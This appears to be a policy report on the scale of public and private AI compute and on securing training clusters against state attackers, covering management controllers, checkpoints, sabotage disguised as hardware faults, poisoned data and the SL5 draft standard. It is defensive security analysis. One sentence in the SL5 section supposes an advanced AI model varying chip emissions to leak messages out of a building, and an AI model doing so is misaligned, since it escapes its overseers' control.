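The US Genesis Mission has four main AI machines under way. Two of them, Lux and Discovery, are at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and will together cost more than $1 billion, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*. The Department of Energy first promised Lux for early 2026, and it was running by November (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer, powering everything from nuclear fusion*). Discovery should follow in 2028. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is building the other two, Equinox and Solstice, with Oracle and Nvidia. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that Equinox would have 10,000 of its Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.3 H100s, so Solstice would be somewhat larger than Colossus was in early 2025.

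Outside Genesis, the US nuclear weapons agency plans two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

Britain's main public machine for AI is Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of the national AI Research Resource. It opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. The government has promised to expand the whole resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Twentyfold growth over five years is 1.8 times a year, the same rate at which public clusters were already growing while falling behind private ones.

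The European Union plans five "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, according to interface, a European think tank. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital cost, and other investors would cover the rest. Under Pilz and colleagues' rules, a company-owned site with that much public money would count as mixed.

By 2025 India's government had arranged subsidised access to about 38,000 AI chips, most of which belong to private cloud providers. It did this through its IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years.

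| Programme or company | Approximate size in H100-equivalents | Who provides the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,400 | The state |
| Equinox (US) | 23,000 | Energy Department, Oracle and Nvidia |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 chips of several kinds | Mostly private cloud providers, with a public subsidy |
| Solstice (US) | 230,000 | Energy Department, Oracle and Nvidia |
| Five AI gigafactories (EU, planned) | At least 500,000 | The EU fund for about a third, other investors for the rest |
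| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | Cloud companies, which rent them out |

If all five public programmes in the table were running at these sizes, together they would have less than half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

China's computing power is harder to measure because Chinese owners publish little and the line between state and company is often unclear. Pilz and colleagues found that about 15% of the world's AI computing power was in China in March 2025. Analysts estimate that one large site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. China's state programmes may therefore face the same kind of gap as other national programmes, with fewer good chips to close it.

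Elsewhere, a few governments do most of the spending. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, tracks 185 state-backed projects. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the money that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals include both announced plans and money already spent. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, so many governments that want computing power independent of private companies will depend on the same supplier as those companies.

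### Comparing the money

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. At that rate the industry spends $5 billion in about two days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

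The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

The figures in each of these pairs cover different things. The $5 billion pays for research projects as well as machines, and private investment pays for salaries as well as chips. Governments also seem to get more chips for their money. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Oak Ridge got a discount of nearly 50% on the chips in Summit, and that companies have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip as the national laboratories.

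A bigger problem for comparing public and private computing power is that companies pay for part of the public programme. In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Microsoft had already offered $60 million, including $40 million in credits for its own cloud. These credits buy time on machines the company has already paid for, so the same hardware can be counted as both public and private.

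Lux is also partly public and partly private. AMD and the Energy Department are both investing in it, and Oak Ridge leases the machine instead of buying it. Gina Tourassi, who directs computing at the laboratory, told GovCIO (*Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*, 2026) that Oak Ridge operates Lux and provides the data, space, power and cooling. A count by legal owner might class Lux as private, although a government-owned laboratory houses and runs it. For security, control of the building and the administrator accounts matters more than legal ownership. Discovery, by contrast, is an ordinary government purchase, according to MeriTalk.

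US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May 2026 that the government would neither design nor build the biggest new machines, and would rely on flexible deals with companies. The American programme will therefore probably stay small relative to the industry. Whether being smaller makes it harder to secure depends on how the cost of security changes with size.

### Does security have to grow with computing power?

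Some security costs depend only weakly on how many chips a site holds. Every site needs fences, guards, shielded rooms, a separate network and a team on duty day and night. If protecting one site properly cost $200 million, that would add a third to El Capitan's hardware cost of about $600 million, but less than 3% to the $7 billion cost of Colossus as it stood in early 2025.

A government with three such sites would pay $600 million in total, while a company with thirty would pay $6 billion. Pilz and colleagues note that governments usually build a few machines for research, whereas large technology companies often build dozens to serve millions of users. Though smaller, the bill would strain a small programme more, and its managers will be tempted to spend the money on chips instead. A company can reduce its bill by keeping its most valuable weights at a few sites, but then it has fewer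 sites for serving customers.

Other costs grow with the number of chips, such as checking hardware for tampering before installation. If someone has altered 1% of the chips in a delivery, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one, whether the delivery has 10,000 chips or a million. Sampling therefore favours large buyers. But if an attacker needs only one altered chip in the right place, a sample will usually miss it, and the owner has to inspect every chip. At $100 a chip, that would cost about $500,000 for Isambard-AI and $10 million for Solstice. This cost is proportional to the number of chips, so neither side gains an advantage, except that a small laboratory may find it easier to recruit enough trustworthy inspectors.

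The cost of vetting and monitoring people depends on how many have access, and a cluster with ten times as many chips does not need ten times as many administrators. If each person trusted with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance of betraying that trust in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one betrayal is about 10% a year with 100 people and 63% with 1,000. A small government cluster with a closed staff would do well against this risk.

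Most national programmes, however, exist to share their machines. By July 2026 the Genesis consortium had more than 340 members, including 142 universities and 157 companies. An ordinary user's account should not give access to a model's weights, but each account is another way into the system. A company that lets only a few dozen engineers access its weights could face less risk from insiders than a public cluster a hundredth of its size, even if the company sells the model's answers to millions of people.

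The strongest argument that size helps security is that some defences themselves use computing power. The main example is AI that searches software for flaws so that the owner can fix them before an attacker finds them. How much searching a cluster needs depends on how much code it runs and how hard its attackers are looking, and very little on how many chips it has. If a thorough, continuous search took 5,000 H100-equivalents, it would occupy almost all of Isambard-AI, about 2% of Solstice and 0.3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A company that builds the best flaw-finding model can also use it before anyone else does.

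This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the results of searching for flaws are easy to share. Public and private clusters run much of the same software, including Linux and Nvidia's drivers, so when a company finds and reports a flaw, it gets fixed for everybody who installs the update. A government can also rent computing power for a search, or ask for it as part of a deal like the Genesis credits. It would still need its own capacity for code it cannot show to outsiders, and for reviewing what users and AI agents do on its machines. The amount of review needed rises with activity, so a small cluster needs less of it.

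A leading model's weights are worth the same to a foreign state wherever they are stored, so a small cluster that holds them faces the same attackers as a large one. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A copy on a machine like that must be protected as strongly as the copies in OpenAI's largest data centres, because a thief will target whichever is easier to reach.

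## Why large AI clusters are hard to secure

How easily a thief can reach a model's weights depends partly on the design of the cluster that holds them. An AI training cluster differs from an office network or an ordinary data centre in ways that weaken several standard defences, and some of those differences also make it fast.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), an American think tank, looked for the resulting gaps in existing rules. Its *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares some of the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international ISO/IEC 27001, with the layout of a single-owner cluster that trains frontier models. FAI concluded that the standards work well for the systems they were designed for, but that they were not designed for AI training. For example, they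 have no common terms for incidents such as tampering with a checkpoint. Operators therefore either treat an AI cluster as a conventional data centre or make up their own rules. This comparison can show what the standards leave out, but not whether attackers use the gaps or how well companies' own rules fill them.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, instead interviewed 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. The report prioritises weaknesses that are specific to AI hardware, take a state's skills to exploit, and are not any single supplier's responsibility to fix. Interviews can reveal unpublished problems, but they can't show how common those problems are.

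The expert studies are also less independent than they look. Asher Brass Gershovich co-wrote the IAPS report, RAND's study of research findings, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). *AI Security Priorities* ranks possible improvements using the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring the company business. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had written them.

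*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. Engineers at AI companies have also published records of what went wrong during training runs. Of these sources, only the engineers' records include counts of events, although nearly all the events are accidents.

### Before the run starts

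An organisation that wants to train a model on 100,000 accelerators has few sellers to choose from. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), although AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. FAI points out that buyers with so few alternatives have little power to demand better security. IAPS adds that someone could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before delivery, and that clusters in Western countries depend on some components from China.

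Each accelerator, network card, switch and disk contains firmware, built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. Most security programs run on the operating system and cannot see what the firmware is doing. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malicious firmware. Some network cards are themselves small computers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) points out that Nvidia's BlueField cards have their own processor, memory and copy of Linux, so wiping a server leaves any changes to the card in place.

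Bad firmware can spread widely through a large cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing number of disk failures during training at Meta to a single firmware bug, which made disks stop accepting new data. Nobody is known to have planted the bug, but a saboteur who got malicious code into a supplier's update could reach every machine that installed it.

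In December 2022, attackers got a malicious component called torchtriton into a test version of PyTorch, a framework many AI developers use to train models. Guo and Tomlinson argue that fierce demand has left the AI hardware supply chain concentrated and poorly secured, and that the rapid development of AI software brings similar risks.

Engineers have to start and update thousands of servers remotely, so they use baseboard management controllers, which are small separate computers on the servers' main boards. These controllers have their own network connections and stay reachable when the server is off, according to runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*. The controllers and the software that supervises the servers and assigns work to them form the management plane.

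Anyone who takes over a controller can change the server's firmware, alter how it starts up or switch it off. The larger danger is that an attacker who gets into one controller may be able to reach the rest, because administrators manage them all through the same network and often the same accounts. FAI therefore treats the management plane as multiplying the damage from any break-in.

There is good evidence that the controllers are weak. In June 2025 CISA (2025) confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in controller firmware from AMI, a company that supplies many server makers. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*. A buyer who had split an order between those four brands to avoid depending on one supplier would have had the same flaw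 in all of them. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that the company's security researchers found in controller firmware and nine working exploits they wrote.

Many of these problems are old. In August 2026, HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, reported that many weaknesses he had identified in 2013 were still present and announced more than a dozen new ones, according to TechSpot. A month earlier, researchers had counted 36,872 management interfaces that anyone could reach from the internet (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). That count covers servers of every kind, and a competent operator would keep a frontier cluster's controllers off the internet. It is therefore stronger evidence that people run these devices carelessly than that the most valuable models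 are exposed.

### Traffic between the chips

During training, each group of chips works on different data, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges the results with the other groups. At Meta, this step repeats about every 20 seconds.

Most network defences belong at the edge of a network or at the boundaries between its parts, where a firewall can examine the traffic. Most traffic in a training cluster never crosses the edge, and there is far too much of it to stop and examine. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes a network that runs at 800 gigabits per second or more. Its engineers found that software was too slow even to adjust the flow of traffic, so they put that job into hardware. Examining the content of the traffic would presumably take more work than adjusting its flow.

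The weights of a model with two trillion parameters fill 4 terabytes if each takes two bytes, and a single link running at 800 gigabits per second could carry them in 40 seconds. With one such link each, 100,000 chips could together send 80 petabits per second. The chips also use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write straight into another's memory. This saves time because the data bypasses the receiving machine's operating system, but it also bypasses the security software there.

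Uninspected internal traffic is a smaller theft risk than these figures might suggest, because a thief still has to get the weights out through a much slower outside connection. IAPS warns, though, that a thief might use the management network or a hidden channel instead. The internal network matters more when an attacker wants to spread from one machine to others or alter the results the chips exchange.

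Checking only part of a data centre's traffic may not help much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, studied devices that intercept this traffic to check whether a country is obeying an AI treaty. Its paper *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that the devices have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, because a country that wanted to cheat would use any channel they missed.

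A cluster of 100,000 chips also no longer fits in one building. Meta joins several nearby buildings into one network, and Microsoft has linked data centres in different parts of the United States with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept or alter the traffic on such connections, a risk that a small cluster in a single hall does not face.

### Checkpoints

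Meta's training system saves a checkpoint of the model every 100 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that is one about every 33 minutes, or 43 a day. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) estimates that a cluster should save 155 checkpoints a day if it has 16,000 accelerators and 967 if it has 100,000, because a larger cluster fails more often and loses more work each time.

The cluster holds copies of the model in memory as well as in the saved files. Salpekar and colleagues split the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of chips, called replicas, which each hold the whole model. If one group fails, its replacement chips fetch the latest weights directly from healthy groups over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. This makes recovery much quicker, but it also means that requests for a copy of the model are normal inside the cluster, so a security team can't treat every such request as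 suspicious.

FAI found that existing standards do not adequately cover who may read or change checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. An attacker with access to checkpoints could take a copy of the unfinished model or alter it before the next restart. Encryption protects a stolen file, but the machines need the key whenever they restart. If restarts happened once a week, two people could approve each use of the key. A cluster that restarts dozens of times a day has to leave approval to software, and an attacker who takes over that software may be able to decrypt checkpoints without stealing the key.

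### Power, cooling and emissions

The training run also depends on pumps, chillers and electrical equipment, which have their own computers and often their own contractors. An attacker who stops the cooling can stop the training without breaching the defences around the model. The NIST draft leaves power and cooling to a separate project, so an operator who followed it fully would still need to secure those systems.

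Claroty, which sells protection for industrial equipment, examined more than 174,000 such devices in data centres and found that 18% were one step away from a system making risky connections to the internet. Claroty has an interest in making the problem look serious, and its sample is not limited to AI clusters, but the figure suggests that many operators don't separate their cooling systems from the internet as well as they think.

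An attack on cooling would be easier to notice than many other kinds of sabotage. Cooling systems caused only two of the 678 unexpected interruptions in one of Meta's training jobs, so several such failures in a week would look unusual.

Chips also leak information through their power use and electromagnetic emissions, which vary with what they are calculating. An attacker with the right equipment can sometimes recover secrets from these signals. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses the power draw of an Nvidia H200 chip to identify what kind of work it is doing. The method is meant to help inspectors, but a spy could take the same measurements.

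An attacker who can tell what a chip is working on still couldn't easily steal the model, because reading terabytes of weights from faint signals would be very slow. Encryption keys are a more realistic target. A common type of key is only 32 bytes long, yet it could decrypt an entire stolen checkpoint. IAPS thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and that secrecy about chip designs makes it hard for independent researchers to check.

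According to FAI, few data-centre standards require strong controls on emissions except at sites that handle classified information. National laboratories that do classified work already have such sites and people who know how to run them. This is one of the few weak points where a government programme may start ahead of most companies.

### When sabotage looks like a broken chip

Large training runs break down often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware failures caused 78% of them.

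The job with 678 interruptions came later and used about 32,000 accelerators. The most common cause was faulty accelerator memory, followed by other devices attached to the servers. From their production data, Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. With the usual method, in which all the chips stop and restart together, recovery takes up to 10 minutes. That can leave as few as 8 useful minutes out of every 18, or 44%.

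Most of these failures produce an error message, and software replaces the faulty machine. Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because a damaged chip gives a wrong answer without producing an error message, and the error spreads to other machines when the chips exchange results. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) deliberately introduced such errors while training small models on one chip, and found that they could seriously disrupt the training. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google has estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

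In Meta's 32,000-chip job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of the interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but finding each cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. A change that large is fairly easy to see once it has spoiled the model's results, but a saboteur would presumably make a smaller change that is harder to detect.

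ByteDance has had similar trouble. Over three months, its fault-handling system recorded 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one, about one in seven of the total. The system found the failures without a clear signal by monitoring for sudden jumps in measurements of training progress, so the damage had already begun when it detected them.

None of these records includes a known case of sabotage, so they show only that sabotage could pass for an accident. They also show that faults are too common for a security team to investigate every one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fault in 10,000 is deliberate, and that a test catches 99% of deliberate faults but wrongly flags 1% of accidental ones. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have 10,000 faults in about four months, and the test would flag about 100 accidents and probably the one attack. Only about 1% of alarms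 would be correct, and engineers who had already investigated dozens of false alarms might not check the next one carefully.

The usual response to a break-in also fits a training run badly. A security team would normally disconnect the suspicious machine, preserve its memory and disks as evidence, wipe it, and restore the data from a backup:

- **Disconnecting the machine** stops every chip that is waiting for its results.
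- **Preserving evidence** takes time, while engineers want to restart at once. At Meta, rebooting the server usually cleared faults in the core of the operating system. A reboot also clears the server's memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder.
- **Wiping the machine** leaves the firmware as it was.
- **Restoring from a backup** works only if the backup is older than the attack. If engineers take three days to notice a problem, Meta's schedule would have produced about 130 checkpoints in the meantime, and any of them might contain the damage.

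Going back three days on a 100,000-chip cluster costs $14.4 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. A manager with only a suspicion will often want to carry on rather than spend that much, particularly if a rival is close behind. FAI lists this cost as one reason detection and response need different rules in an AI cluster.

Automatic repair software also makes large clusters harder to secure. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how firmware reads signals such as temperature and voltage, the management plane turns them into a diagnosis, and other software takes machines out of service or returns them. Someone who falsified the readings might be able to remove healthy machines or keep a faulty one running without touching the training software.

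Better reliability engineering does help security, though. Salpekar and colleagues developed a method that lets the other groups of chips keep working while one group recovers. This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time from 44% to 80%, so disconnecting a suspicious server wastes less computing time. They also run the same calculation on different servers and compare the results, which should expose a server that gives wrong answers, whether or not someone tampered with it. A careful saboteur might make the server give correct answers during the test, but that is harder than breaking it.

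### What changes with size

If each chip fails as often as in the Llama 3 run, the number of failures rises in proportion to the number of chips. The table applies that rate to two planned machines of the US Genesis Mission, to Britain's Isambard-AI and to Colossus as it stood in early 2025, assuming that a single job uses the whole machine. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how much the weekly total would vary by chance if failures were independent. It is roughly the square root of the average weekly total.

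| Cluster | Accelerators | Time between failures | Failures in an average week | Chance variation from week to week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 9 hours | 18 | 4 |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 5 hours | 33 | 6 |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 30 minutes | 330 | 18 |
| Colossus | 200,000 | 15 minutes | 660 | 26 |

Newer chips may fail more or less often than those in the Llama 3 run, and Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips suggests that the table understates failures on the largest machines. The table still shows that sabotage is easier to hide on a large cluster. Ten extra failures in a week would raise Isambard-AI's total by more than half, and somebody would probably ask why, but on Solstice they would be well within normal variation.

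A small cluster has an advantage here, but it may not have the staff to use it. Meta built a tool that finds the server responsible for a stalled job. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 accelerators whose operators rely mainly on the error codes that Nvidia's driver reports. This is sensible for ordinary faults, but silent corruption may not produce a code.

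A larger cluster also has more buildings, cables, devices and deliveries to protect. Other weaknesses barely depend on size. An attacker who takes over a cluster's management plane controls the whole cluster, whether it is Isambard-AI or Meta's. A thief needs only one checkpoint to steal a model. Each link between chips is about as hard to inspect in a small cluster as in a large one, although a small cluster has fewer links. Small buyers are worse off with suppliers, because a public laboratory ordering 5,000 chips has less influence over Nvidia than a company ordering 500,000, unless the laboratory's government is willing to use the law.

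### Shared scientific machines

FAI assumed a cluster with one owner and one user. National programmes mostly share their machines, which creates further risks. SecurityWeek reported on Lava Labs' list of ten risks to AI infrastructure, which largely overlaps with FAI's list. It covers firmware, networks, management controllers, suppliers and facility systems, but also includes the unsafe separation of customers who share hardware.

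The type of access matters as much as the number of users. A commercial chatbot user sends text and gets an answer, while a scientist on a supercomputer usually logs in and runs their own programs. This gives a malicious user, or someone with a stolen account, many more ways to probe the system. Guo and Tomlinson mention programs that break out of their assigned area, and accelerators that still hold one user's data in memory when the next user's job begins.

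They also describe a three-way trust problem. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to protect the machine from both. All three parties can be present on Venado: OpenAI owns the model, Los Alamos operates the machine, and scientists are the users. If something went wrong, each might reasonably suspect the other two.

Commercial clouds show how difficult it is to keep users apart. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out AI chips. On one cluster, they could see 532 names and endpoints on the internal network, some belonging to other customers. Another provider gave them a monitoring page whose password could open every customer's records, including those of a national intelligence agency. On a third cluster, they managed to run code in a second account they had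 set up to act as the victim. The providers fixed the problems the team reported.

These were private companies, and the article doesn't include the number of clusters with each fault, so it isn't evidence of how well public laboratories do the same job. Leading AI companies avoid much of the risk by renting whole machines and giving the provider very limited access. National laboratories have shared supercomputers among outside scientists for decades, and helped NIST write its security guidance for such systems. They probably know more about managing outside users than most young cloud companies, but they have less experience of doing so on a machine that holds something a foreign state would spend $1 billion to steal.

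A public programme could let outsiders send questions to its most valuable models without letting them run programs on the same hardware. That would remove many of these risks. But scientists who want to connect a model to their own simulations would have to move data between two systems, and some would ask for an exception.

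## What a cluster built to resist a state attacker would need

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to design these weaknesses out of a cluster. It is a first draft of what RAND's highest security level would require in practice. The SL5 Task Force, which has groups for machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff, wrote the standard, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. More than 100 security engineers from AI laboratories, US intelligence agencies and elsewhere have contributed to the work, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team is now building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies. Its head, Lisa Thiergart, has founded a company to make SL5 achievable, so she has a stake in laboratories wanting it.

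The draft adds requirements to 43 controls, in ten groups, from SP 800-53, the NIST standard that FAI found was not designed for AI training. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because a laboratory that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start on those now. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's rules for cloud services that hold secret information, so a cluster that met all the draft's requirements would still fall short of the full standard. Nobody has yet built such a cluster, so the draft is good evidence of what specialists think SL5 needs, but not of whether those measures would work.

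### The building

The design has nested layers. Inside the outer fence is what the draft calls a Red Zone, a building or set of rooms that follows the rules US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a gapless barrier that blocks sound and radio signals, and it has windows only where safety rules require them. Equipment that smooths the power supply keeps outsiders from learning what the chips are doing from the electricity they draw. People enter one at a time through pairs of interlocking doors, and phones, cameras, microphones and wireless devices stay outside.

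Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if secrets are in locked containers, or within 5 minutes if they are in open storage. A running cluster presumably counts as open storage, because the weights have to be in the chips' memory.

The racks that hold the most valuable models need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Without it, a spy might pick up stray emissions, or an advanced AI model might deliberately vary the chips' emissions to send messages out of the building. The draft leaves open whether every rack needs this much shielding.

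All this is expensive but mostly familiar, because governments and their contractors have built such rooms for decades. Cooling a cluster inside one is a less familiar problem. Nearly all of the cluster's power turns into heat, and every pipe and duct that carries the heat away has to pass through the barrier without weakening it.

The larger burden is on the people who work there. Any computer with a network path to the protected information must be inside a Red Zone, so the researchers would have to work there too. They could not work on these systems from home or join a video call with a colleague in another city.

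### A network with no outside connection

The protected network inside the Red Zone has no connection to any outside network. Laboratories would train, test and run their most sensitive models on it, but they could not sell access to those models over the internet. To release a model, they would have to put a copy somewhere less secure. MATS describes the aim as protecting companies' core internal operations, which fits this limit. If Aschenbrenner is right that clusters serving customers need the same protection as training clusters, the SL5 design is incomplete because it does not cover the clusters that serve customers.

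RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that engineers could build highly secure sites today with proven technology, if the sites only ran finished models. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry would make such sites unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. Training is harder to protect in this way because engineers keep changing the software.

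The protected network contains weight enclaves, isolated parts of the cluster where the most valuable models train and run. People elsewhere on the network can send a model questions and receive answers, but they cannot reach its weights. A device also physically limits how fast data can leave the enclave. The draft does not set a figure for this limit, but at one megabit per second, a 4-terabyte model would take about a year to copy. The limit works even if nobody notices the thief, as long as the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave.

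Several kinds of research need direct access to a model's weights. One is interpretability, which studies a model's internal calculations to find out how it works. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token. Recording all of them for a single page of text would produce about 2.2 gigabytes of data, which would take about five hours to leave the enclave at one megabit per second. The draft proposes putting the analysis tools inside the enclave and sending out only the results.

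Much interpretability research involves writing and running code interactively, which nobody may do inside an enclave. Engineers must test each program and sign it cryptographically before it runs, so that the machines can check that it is an approved version. If testing and signing took a day for each program, a researcher who would normally try 20 small variations in an afternoon, each depending on the last result, would need four working weeks.

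Researchers could reduce the delay by practising on a less dangerous model outside the enclave, where the draft permits quick experiments. This helps them find mistakes in code, but it doesn't help with behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, which is often what safety researchers most want to study. Under the draft, AI models would also write and run many experiments themselves, in confined areas of the wider network. That could save researchers' time, but it would give security teams much more code to watch.

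### Training across several sites

For the largest training runs, the most restrictive rule is that each enclave must be inside one facility. An owner may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Data too large for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted disks.

At Meta's pace of about one step every 20 seconds, two sites linked by a daily courier would exchange updates only once every 4,320 steps. Even a training method that needed an exchange only every 500 steps would require a courier every 2.8 hours. The rule therefore makes it impractical to train one model across distant sites, and the draft lists this as a key open question. A company that could not get enough electricity at one site would have to train a smaller model or accept weaker security.

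Another option is to protect the cable. The draft requires all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to travel in hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is feasible between neighbouring buildings, but over 1,000 kilometres someone would have to armour and monitor the whole route.

National programmes would lose less from this rule than companies would, and the companies with the largest clusters would lose the most. Isambard-AI fits in one hall, and the US national laboratories have designed machines such as Solstice for a single site.

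Less sensitive traffic may cross between facilities, but it must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of defeating each device, the chance of defeating both would be 0.25%. Flaws are often not independent, though, as the AMI firmware flaw in four server brands showed. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, so two devices could meet the rule and still share a component or a weakness in the encryption method.

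Using two devices also makes the link less reliable, because a fault in either one stops the traffic. If each device were down for 9 hours a year, the link would be down for about 18. The draft leaves open how to provide backups without creating another way in for attackers.

### Hostile data

A training cluster has to bring in huge amounts of text, images and code from outside, and a limit on outbound data does not keep out poisoned examples.

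The draft therefore treats poisoned data as malicious code. New material first goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, and people review all of it or a sample. The laboratory records which version of the software screened each item so that it can recheck old data when the software improves.

The amount of data makes human review difficult. If a laboratory collected 10 billion documents and its software flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have a million to read. At two minutes each, that would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 18 years of work for one person. A less sensitive filter would reduce the work but let more hostile data through. Researchers would also have to wait for screening whenever they wanted a newly published dataset or piece of software.

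According to the paper, reliably detecting poisoned training data is still an open research problem, and even the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A cluster could therefore have excellent protection against theft and still train on data that a foreign state had poisoned, and spending more on physical security would not fix this.

### Accelerators and their host machines

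Each accelerator is in a server whose ordinary processor, the host, loads programs and moves data. In most clusters, an attacker who controls the host can get at data in the accelerator. The draft starts from the assumption that this has already happened and requires accelerators that protect themselves:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker puts a secret key in each accelerator, which gives it an identity that nobody should be able to forge.
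2. When the accelerator starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It rejects anything else, even if the host orders it to continue.
3. It then produces a signed record of the firmware it is running. Other machines check this record before they send it any data.
4. Data arrives encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory before decrypting the data, and encrypts the results before letting the host back in.
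5. Accelerators also encrypt everything they send to one another, and they run only signed programs.

An attacker might still misuse approved programs. Programs that copy or add numbers are harmless alone, but a hostile host might run many of them in an order that gradually moves the weights into an output. The draft suggests making the accelerator check the order of operations, or combining small operations into larger programs that engineers have tested for leaks. It leaves open whether either method would be practical for training or interpretability. Researchers in both fields change their programs often, and each change would require repeating the checks.

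Buyers cannot add most of these features. Chip makers have to include them before tapeout, when they send a finished design to the factory. Some current chips have confidential computing, which covers part of the list. But the draft also requires tamper protection wherever unencrypted data appears, including the parts of the chip that do the calculations. Another open question in the draft is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for deployment.

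As a possible alternative, Gekker and colleagues describe a separate hardware module that protects the weights. They suggest it for highly sensitive sites where the protection in ordinary chips is not enough. The module would also have to come from a hardware company, so it would not remove the dependence on suppliers.

Someone at the factory could also alter a chip to add a backdoor that bypasses every other defence. The draft asks for X-rays and electrical tests of critical parts. It also asks buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, mainly to confirm that the security features work, but a sample could miss a single altered chip.

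### Two people at all times

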